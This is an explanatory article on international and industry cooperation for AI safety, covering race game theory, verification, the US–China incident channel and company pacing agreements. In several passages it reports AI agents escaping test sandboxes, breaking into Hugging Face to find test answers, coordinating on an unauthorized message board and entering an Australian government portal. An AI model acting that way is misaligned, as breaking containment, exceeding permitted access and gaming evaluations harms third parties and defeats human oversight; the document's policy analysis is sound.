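# International Cooperation for AI Safety and the Concentration of Power and Wealth

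## Why AI safety is a problem between states, and what a guarantee would require

International cooperation on AI safety is the effort by governments, companies and researchers to agree on limits and checks that would keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm. The feared harms include new biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. Proposals range from a hotline for reporting accidents to a worldwide halt on development or a single laboratory that several states own jointly. They mostly concern frontier models, the most capable AI systems at a given time, and two kinds of system that developers hope to build later. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do essentially all the economically useful work that people do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues,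 2025) defines the second kind, superintelligence, as AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks".

These harms cross borders, so a country that regulates its own developers carefully is still exposed to what others build. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that would help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction unless its developer secured it properly. If only one state requires such precautions, its people may face the same danger from systems built elsewhere, and it will have weakened its own AI industry for little benefit.

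Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a halt, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A joint US–Chinese pause that was not enforced on other countries might last a couple of years before others caught up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model that suggests six months may be too low. In the model, a follower makes much of its progress by copying the leader's discoveries, so it slows down as the gap closes and less remains to copy. Gan takes from a published scenario a follower that trails by six months but needs twelve to catch a leader that has stopped. In his model, those figures imply that about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from copying, though nobody has measured that share. Even twelve months is much shorter than the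 decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt might need.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) escaped the isolated computers meant to hold them while the company was testing their hacking skills. In July 2026 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, largely to find answers to the test. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the unauthorized message board they used. They were inside Hugging Face's systems by July 11, but OpenAI didn't uncover their activity until after an alert on July 19, although one of its teams had seen traffic on an earlier message board in late May. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) also lists a case that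 crossed a border. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health-statistics portal in June, and Australia's prime minister complained that the company took too long to reveal it. Some critics blame careless security at the companies more than the technology. The United States and China still agreed in September to alert each other to serious AI incidents, though The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that President Trump was reluctant to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

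### The race as a collective action problem

The payoff table below shows the reason for that reluctance. Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose whether to pause developing more capable AI or to race ahead. The numbers are Gan's, with A's payoff first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| **A races** | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

In this model, survival is worth 1 to each of two countries and full control over the technology is worth 4. They share control equally if they make the same choice, and a country that races alone takes all of it. The chance of a catastrophe that wipes out everything of value is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × (1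 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0 if both race. If only one races, it gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 and the other gets 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6.

A does better by racing whether B pauses (3.2 against 2.5) or races (1.0 against 0.6). The same is true for B, so both race and get 1.0, when both could have had 2.5 by pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard picture of the AI race as a collective action problem. Each party wants joint restraint but cannot get it by restraining only itself. The numbers are made up for illustration, and Gan writes that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and control.

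Researchers dispute whether real governments face the payoffs in this table. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, a preprint without peer review) models a race in which the harm from losing control of a superintelligence can exceed the benefit of winning. If both states fear that harm enough, each pauses out of self-interest, whatever the other does. If they fear it somewhat less, each pauses if it trusts the other to do the same. In a third case, the leading state pauses while the one behind races because it sees a chance to win. The original dilemma remains mainly when the two states are nearly level and fear catastrophe less than the rival's victory.

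Gan's own formula gives a similar result. If the risk of catastrophe from a single racer rises from 20 to 40 percent, the payoff to racing alone falls from 3.2 to 2.2, below the 2.5 from a joint pause. Above 34 percent, neither side gains by cheating on a partner that keeps to the pause, although each would still race if it expected the other to. Beliefs about risk therefore determine whether states face this trust version of the game, in which reassurance is nearly enough, or the dilemma, in which an agreement has to deter cheating. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited at present.

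*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a related conclusion for two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other do it. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing is stable. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can be stable, and at high risk only restraint is. Restraint is harder to maintain if firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm that speeds up can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. So even parties that want to hold back need to know what the others are doing.

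### The parts of a guarantee

A safety guarantee between rivals is justified confidence that everyone is following a safety rule and that someone will catch and stop any breach in time. This confidence can be stronger or weaker, but it never amounts to proof. A guarantee needs a rule, a way to detect breaches, a response to them, and durability.

The rule has to be something that inspectors can check, such as a cap on the computing power used to train one model. But as Baker and colleagues point out, confirming that a developer stayed under the cap does not show that the cap keeps people safe.

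Detection means confirming that a state's declared AI work is what the state claims, and that it has no undeclared work elsewhere. A state can refuse to cooperate with inspectors, but other states may treat refusal as a sign of guilt, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

Detecting a violation does not by itself stop it. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and when it finds an apparent violation, it mostly reports the case to the UN Security Council, where states decide what to do. An AI agreement would also need a way to respond to violations, and the response must be one that the injured state would really carry out. In Gan's table, a country that discovers it is pausing alone would restart its own program, because doing so moves it from 0.6 to 1.0. The threat to restart is therefore credible, but carrying it out would bring back the race that the agreement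 was supposed to end.

A guarantee is durable if its other parts keep working as technology changes. In Gan's model, the stock of AI chips doubles every six months even while both countries pause, so a country that starts cheating later can move faster. A follower that breaks the pause on its first day needs 12 months to catch the leader, but only 8.6 months if it waits a year and 5.7 if it waits two. An inspection system that takes ten months to find a violation would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. Faster detection would help a great deal. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that with close to real-time monitoring, a cheater might have only hours to make a decisive move.

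### When cheating does not pay

A rough condition ties these parts together. A party has reason to comply when

G < p × (S + B)

where G is what it would gain by cheating, p is the chance that the others catch it in time, S is the penalty they then impose and B is the value of the membership benefits it loses. This is an illustration. It treats a state as a single calculating actor that knows all four quantities, which no state does.

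In the payoff table, a country that cheats while the other pauses gets 3.2 instead of 2.5, so G is 0.7. If the other country catches it in time and restarts, the cheater's payoff falls to 1.0. It loses the 0.7 it hoped to gain, which serves as the penalty S, and the 1.5 by which cooperation beats an open race, which is B. The condition becomes 0.7 < p × 2.2, so p must exceed about 32 percent. Sanctions worth a further 1.0 would lower this threshold to 22 percent.

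A one-in-three chance of being caught is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a state that cheated anyway would get away with it 68 percent of the time. A guarantee in the ordinary sense would require a higher chance of detection, and therefore more costly monitoring. Under Gan's cost assumptions, the most monitoring that both countries would willingly pay for at the start of a pause still leaves a secret program with about an even chance of success. Those costs include only money and effort, not the military secrets that inspectors might learn, which may matter more to a defense ministry.

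The condition is harder to meet when cheating could bring a decisive advantage, a lead in technology or force large enough to dominate all rivals. Suppose control of the technology is worth 40 instead of 4. The gain from cheating rises to 13.3, and the required chance of detection doubles to 66 percent, even if we generously assume that the others can take back everything the cheater won. If the largest loss they can inflict is still 2.2, no amount of inspection is enough, because p would have to exceed 1. A state that has already secured a decisive advantage can also refuse punishment, so detection after that point does not count towards p.

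One of the main disagreements in this subject is therefore over how likely a breach is to be decisive. Gan's model gives some reason to doubt that it would be. In the model, a follower that cheats undetected through a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader then restarts and is still the first to develop AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The cheater benefits only if it can use its lead while it lasts. A state might expect to do so if it thought AI would give it a crippling cyberweapon.

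### Concentration of power and concentration of wealth

The obvious way to strengthen a guarantee is to give somebody more authority, which raises two distinct dangers, concentration of power and concentration of wealth. Power is concentrated when a few people, firms or states can decide for others and coerce them without effective checks. Wealth is concentrated when a few own most of the valuable assets or collect most of the income from them. The two often occur together, because money buys influence and people can use office to make money, but they don't have to.

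The treaty that Scher and colleagues draft would concentrate power without obviously enriching anyone. The United States and China would be the initial members of an executive council that governs what all participating states may train, while the AI industry and financial markets would bear losses. Safety rules could instead concentrate wealth without concentrating power, if they made a handful of companies very rich by keeping newcomers out but courts, tax authorities and voters could still overrule those companies. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear something close to this, that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits.

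Raising any term on the right side of the compliance condition has this kind of drawback. Raising p requires somebody to see more of what everyone else is doing, raising S requires somebody who can hurt a powerful state, and raising B gives somebody a say over who receives the benefits. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could centralize information and power, and they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. An authority that can prevent every state from building advanced AI would, almost by definition, be hard for any state to stop, which is why some critics think this approach would eventually lead to a de facto world government.

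The danger remains without such an authority. If a decisive advantage is possible, the winner of an unregulated race would hold it, and that winner could be a single government or company, bound by no treaty and answerable to nobody abroad. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would open some paths to authoritarian rule, but judge the risk smaller than on the present course. They favor a halt, and someone who doubts that any lead would be decisive could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion. The risk also depends on how strong the arrangement is. A hotline between two governments, for example, gives hardly anyone new authority but cannot make anyone stop developing AI.

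## Talks, incident alerts and shared testing between governments

In the lightest kind of cooperation, officials talk, warn each other about accidents and compare ways of testing AI models, but every government remains free to build what it likes. This can keep an accident from turning into a conflict and get news of a danger to people who can act on it.

### How an incident alert works

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes and breaks into the network of a hospital in Shanghai. Chinese officials see an intrusion from American computers and could easily take it for a deliberate attack. An alert might prevent that mistake, but four things have to happen in order:

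1. The company notices what its agent has done and reports it to the US government.
2. US officials judge whether the incident meets a threshold that the two governments have settled in advance.
3. An office in Washington tells its counterpart in Beijing what happened, which systems the agent reached and whether it is still running.
4. Technical staff in both countries stop the agent, close the security hole it used and look for other victims.

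Each step depends on the one before it, so weaknesses multiply. Suppose each of the four steps works 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The whole sequence then works about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). If companies report only 20 percent of incidents because no law requires them to, that falls to about 10 percent, and a perfect communication line between the capitals would raise it only to about 13 percent.

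Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the US government broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But the reports go to the state's emergency services office, which isn't a party to any arrangement with Beijing. Reporting also depends on companies noticing incidents, and OpenAI was slow to discover the Hugging Face break-in.

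The threshold for an alert is hard to settle. Triolo expects that one trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Infostart's *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026) reports that officials in earlier talks discussed incidents that reach the level of national security.

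These definitions would cover different incidents. The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's trigger but probably not Chan's, since it didn't close a hospital or do comparable damage. Officials could disagree about whether it was a national security matter. The OpenAI agent that got into an Australian health portal would not meet Triolo's trigger, because Australia is not one of the two countries.

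A low threshold for incident alerts would produce many of them, and each might reveal a company's secrets or show a rival which attacks work. A high threshold would leave out near misses that engineers could learn from. Without a threshold, officials have to decide during a crisis whether to admit an embarrassing failure to a competitor, and they will often have good reasons to keep quiet.

The other government also has to believe the alert. A state that had attacked the hospital on purpose would also call it an accident, so the alert needs evidence, such as records of what the agent did. Companies and intelligence agencies will be reluctant to hand over those records. Triolo thinks a channel could remain useful when tensions are high, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

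### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US–China arrangement began in May 2026, when the two presidents agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York for about eight hours. Their agenda included a way to notify each other of AI incidents, according to *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune.

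On September 25 the White House announced the result in a fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and agreed to set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". The US government now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, not only for systems smarter than people. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) shows that Beijing confirmed both steps but kept the word AI in its announcement. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the new name. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

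Of the four steps above, this agreement covers only the message from one government to the other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two sides would have to tell each other. Neither government appears to have published an answer since. Commentators compare the channel to the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, but there is no shared understanding of what an AI incident looks like. The Tribune notes that both sides in the Cold War understood what a nuclear incident looked like.

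The talks also depend on trade relations. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry says the dialogue is part of the trade consultations that Bessent and He already lead, and that the two men held its first session in September. This brings AI to the attention of senior officials, but it also means that any trade dispute could disrupt the channel. On November 16 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on renting advanced chips remotely, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. An alert channel is most useful when relations are bad, so the two governments would do well to let technical staff keep it running even if the trade talks collapse.

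Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. Neither leader announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

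A day later Bessent told CNBC about a further understanding, on military AI. He described it in more than one way, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. Only the second version would allow a general to order an attack and then let AI pick every target without review.

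No written statement from the meeting included the understanding, according to VOA. TechRadar's *Trump et Xi Jinping s'accordent pour empêcher l'IA de prendre seule* points out that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so it can make decisions faster than its adversaries. He worries that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people. Requiring human approval gives people little control if they have only seconds to decide.

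The two presidents' next opportunity to talk is the G20 summit near Miami on December 14–15. Trump has said China will send representatives, but not how senior they will be, according to RMF24's *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?*. Any meeting with Xi will also have to cover tariffs and the trade truce. A broader G20 agreement on AI looks unlikely because the US hosts want a shorter agenda. They have not invited the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, according to myportal.gr's *Δεν προσκαλούν τους επικεφαλής του ΔΝΤ και της Παγκόσμιας Τράπεζας στη G20*.

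### Sharing tests

In his November 10 speech, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported.

Governments can most easily share testing methods. American officials might explain how they test whether a model can help someone make a dangerous virus, and Chinese officials might adopt the procedure. Both countries would then test better, but the Americans would not learn whether any Chinese company had run the test or how its model scored. The two governments could learn more by testing the same publicly available model and comparing results, which would show whether they measure danger in the same way. They would learn most by testing each other's unreleased models, but that would expose commercial and military secrets. Of these options, Bessent spoke only of exchanging practices.

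Even exchanging test methods carries a risk, since a detailed test for a dangerous skill partly describes the skill. Governments could reduce this risk by sharing the procedure and scoring rules but withholding the most sensitive questions.

Countries on friendlier terms already cooperate more. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test advanced models. An international network of these institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Institutes in the network have tested the same models together and learned where small differences in procedure lead to different conclusions.

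The network can make test results easier to compare and can share expertise with governments that have little. It cannot force a company to hand over a model or delay a release, and it cannot inspect a country that hasn't joined. It could still be useful in an emergency. Triolo suggests that existing safety institutions could house the technical staff for an alert channel. People who have tested the same models together would also understand each other's warnings faster.

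### The Call for Control and the United Nations

Days before the Washington summit, a group of other governments asked for considerably more. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on September 21, they make three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks.
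- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

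The Finnish president's page lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries are Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland has two signatories, its president and its prime minister. Some accounts give the number of countries as 22. The text remains open for other leaders to endorse.

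The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, South Korea and India did not sign. The companies that the signatories most want to restrain are therefore mostly outside their jurisdiction, though the signatories have some influence over them as customers. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, welcomes the appeals but argues that countries should act now, including by closing their markets to companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI. A small country that tried this alone would mostly deprive itself of AI services, but the European Union's market is large enough that companies would find it costly to leave.

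The proposed institution would come closer to a safety guarantee than anything the United States and China have announced, because it would deal with standards and verification. But the signatories only ask UN members to "explore" it, and convening states does not oblige them to act.

The UN mechanisms it would build on are weaker still. The General Assembly created two in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts who review existing research and write a yearly report. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting where governments discuss such findings with companies, researchers and civil society. Aguirre recounts that in September the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling".

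A panel like this can give a government without its own AI experts an assessment that comes from neither a company nor a rival state. It might also help states agree on what counts as a serious incident. But it cannot enter a laboratory or demand a company's records, and its mandate does not cover military AI. The Global Dialogue gives small countries a place to speak, but it cannot adopt binding rules.

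### Who should set the rules

Trump rejected international control of AI at the UN in September and in Shenzhen. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but also that the technology had some bad elements and people had to watch it, according to VOA. The best argument for his position is that the United States is ahead and might lose its lead under global rules. Bessent argues that this lead is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models that attackers already use, according to AsiaOne. Rules that American companies obeyed and others evaded could leave Americans less safe.

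This is a serious argument against rules that nobody can check, but a much weaker one against incident reports and testing, which would hardly slow American companies down. A lead also does not protect Americans from accidents at their own companies, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were American. If Bessent's account of the military understanding is right, the administration has accepted negotiated restraint in one area. It therefore seems to object mainly to an international regulator, and less to agreements between governments.

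China wants the United Nations to have a central role in a fairer system of AI governance, and its foreign ministry calls the talks with Washington an important pathway toward AI that benefits everyone, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. One argument for a central UN role is that it would give countries without advanced AI a say in rules that affect them. China has also courted such countries directly, forming AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, in July, according to Asia Times (2026).

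The Tribune suspects that Beijing is taking moral credit while conceding nothing on capability. China did not sign a call for the kind of UN-based institution that its diplomats seem to favor, which supports that suspicion. Beijing could answer that the United States rejects such an institution and keeps tightening chip controls, so Chinese restraint would only lock in the American lead. That explains why China might refuse to slow down alone, but not why Chinese companies could not accept independent testing.

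Other countries complain that the United States and China could set AI rules for everyone else. The Tribune warns that talks between the two could grow into such an effort, and urges India to help define "incident" and "capability threshold" before the two powers do. India did not sign the Call for Control, but it has long argued that AI governance must not make permanent the gap between countries with and without advanced AI.

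The best reply is that someone has to start, and these two countries have the most capable developers. An alert channel imposes no duty on other countries, and two governments can agree on a procedure much faster than 193 governments can. The Tribune concedes that competition for foreign markets may keep the two powers from colluding and give countries such as India some leverage.

The channel gives Washington and Beijing early knowledge, though little new authority. They would hear first about a dangerous new capability or a security hole that affects the whole world, and could decide whom to tell and when. A third country might then hear late, as Australia complained it did about the intrusion into its health portal. The shared incident reports that the Call for Control asks for would reduce this advantage if Washington and Beijing took part.

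### Which parts of a guarantee exist

Governments have so far agreed on very little of what a guarantee needs. The US–China arrangement does not limit what either country may build or train. The military understanding comes closest to a rule, but inspectors would be unable to check compliance until the two sides define what counts as a major operation and what part a human plays in it.

Detection still depends on what companies choose or have to report, and on what each state's spies find out. An alert channel barely raises the chance of catching a cheater, because a government that was breaking a rule on purpose would not report itself. The two governments also have not agreed on any penalty or joint response.

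Talks can still help where each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, according to VOA. He also thinks September's modest results may be near the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up.

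It is also doubtful that cooperation between the US and China will last, because so much depends on Trump and Xi. Trump, who has two years left in office, told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", The Straits Times reports.

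## Agreements among AI companies to slow down

Companies that build frontier models could also agree among themselves to slow down, whether or not their governments do. Suppose four developers sign such an agreement and choose a trigger, such as an AI system that can do most of the work of building its successor. Outside evaluators based at each company test for it. When any of the four reaches the trigger, all four stop training more capable models until the evaluators confirm that the safeguards are good enough. In the meantime, the evaluators monitor every large training run and tell the other companies if one cheats.

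An agreement among the four companies to pause at a set trigger would ease the prisoner's dilemma, because no company would have to hold back alone, but the details are difficult to work out. A company close to the trigger would have a reason to test less thoroughly. The companies behind may not want a common pause, because it keeps the leader ahead, and the leader wouldn't agree to pause alone, because the others would catch up. The agreement would also bind only these four companies. If a fifth developer kept going, they would eventually have to restart or let it overtake them.

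No group of AI companies has announced an agreement to slow down. But during 2026, most of the leading American developers endorsed the idea, and Anthropic gave outside evaluators access.

### From the employees' letter to Amodei's plan

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to pace automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted these tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signers included senior executives, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI backed them in a company statement, reprinted in the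 blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive went further on September 12. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that companies should slow down now. AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, and he fears that a more capable swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can now study deception and similar failures in real models, which they could not do in 2023. Under his plan, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. It has three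 steps:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of AI progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

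Anthropic committed to step 1 of the plan, letting in independent evaluators, and called on governments to require it of other companies. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon expressed support, and that Altman promised OpenAI would let in evaluators too. But Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that letting outsiders observe a company is different from slowing down. Any slowdown under the plan depends on someone other than Anthropic.

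Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets for its own development, used to include a stronger promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The company removed that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Both this decision and the September essay reflect the prisoner's dilemma. The old pledge, however, gave outsiders a condition they could hold Anthropic to. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible to build, but Anthropic itself would decide whether that condition was met.

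Meta did not endorse a joint slowdown. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that developers already have a strong incentive to fix how their models behave because customers will never buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. That incentive works best when the product harms the customer. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim was another company. About 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI research model, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, so customers had no chance to refuse it.

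The governments whose help Amodei wanted were also unenthusiastic. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", and the state newspaper China Daily objected that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", as Tom's Hardware reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. China has some reason to object, because Amodei wants American companies to slow down while export controls keep China behind. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares this with the case in Roussel and colleagues' model where the leader pauses and the follower sprints. In that model, the follower stops sprinting when it fears catastrophe more, and cutting off its chips does not have the same effect.

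### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic announced in October that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had accepted its offer. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

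Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in narrow categories that it has defined in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). This protection is useful because a company that hides an embarrassing finding as a trade secret at least risks a public complaint. Other evaluators have more limited roles. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviews only the part of Anthropic's risk report on chemical and biological weapons and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

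These terms followed difficult negotiations. Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The information that best shows how dangerous a model is may also be the information its developer most wants to keep from competitors. In December, thezvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it was good that the companies were letting evaluators in, but that they were not giving them the full employee-like access they had promised.

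Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Anthropic and OpenAI also pick their own evaluators, while bank examiners work for a regulator the bank did not choose. More staff would help with the workload, but a company could still replace a strict evaluator with a more lenient one unless someone else made the appointment.

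For a joint slowdown, evaluators would also have to measure how fast a company is moving, and the companies have not agreed on a unit. Amodei has suggested a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve AI, and he compares it to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that a data center training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions, whereas satellites could count missiles. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, but they would still need something to measure, such as the computing power used for training or the share of research that AI does without people. Amodei concedes that companies might find ways around limits on inputs, and the share of research is partly a matter of judgment.

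### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and six executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which again uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

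The one-page text describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the wording.

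The accord brings in Meta, and Zuckerberg called it "a significant positive step". But it is voluntary, with no trigger for a slowdown and no limit on the pace of development. Business Standard notes in *US AI accord* that it also lacks a common auditor and a single testing method. An auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls if they work as designed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, stay optimistic and "police yourselves".

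The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set common standards, and accepted that lawmakers might later turn the four layers into law. Trump has since created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by around the start of February 2027, within 120 days of its creation on October 4, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

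### How a safety agreement can work like a cartel

A company that slows down alone usually loses money, but competitors that slow down together may make more. Suppose four firms sell identical AI services. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to supply. In the Cournot model, a standard description of competition among a few firms, each firm chooses its most profitable output given what the others produce. Each firm therefore supplies (100 − 10) / (4 + 1) = 18 units. Total output is 72, the price is 28, and the firms' combined profit is 72 × (28 − 10) = 1,296.

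Now the firms agree, for the sake of safety, to sell no more than 45 units in total. The price rises to 55 and their joint profit rises to 45 × (55 − 10) = 2,025. No other cap would earn them more, so 45 is also the output a monopolist would choose.

| | Output | Price | Firms' profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent choices | 72 | 28 | 1,296 | 2,592 |
| Shared cap | 45 | 55 | 2,025 | 1,012.5 |

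Buyers' surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay, falls by 1,579.5. Most of that, 1,215, comes from people who still buy the service and pay 27 more for each of the 45 units. The other 364.5 comes from purchases that no longer happen. The firms gain only 729, less than half of what buyers lose. That loss may be worth accepting if the cap prevents a disaster, but the firms would earn the same extra profit even if the AI were harmless.

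Each firm also has a reason to cheat. If the other three each keep to their share of 11.25 units, the fourth can earn about 791 by selling 28 units, compared with 506 if it complies. Cartels often collapse because their members cannot tell who is cheating. An inspector who could identify cheaters would help sustain a safety agreement, but would also help sustain a price-raising cartel.

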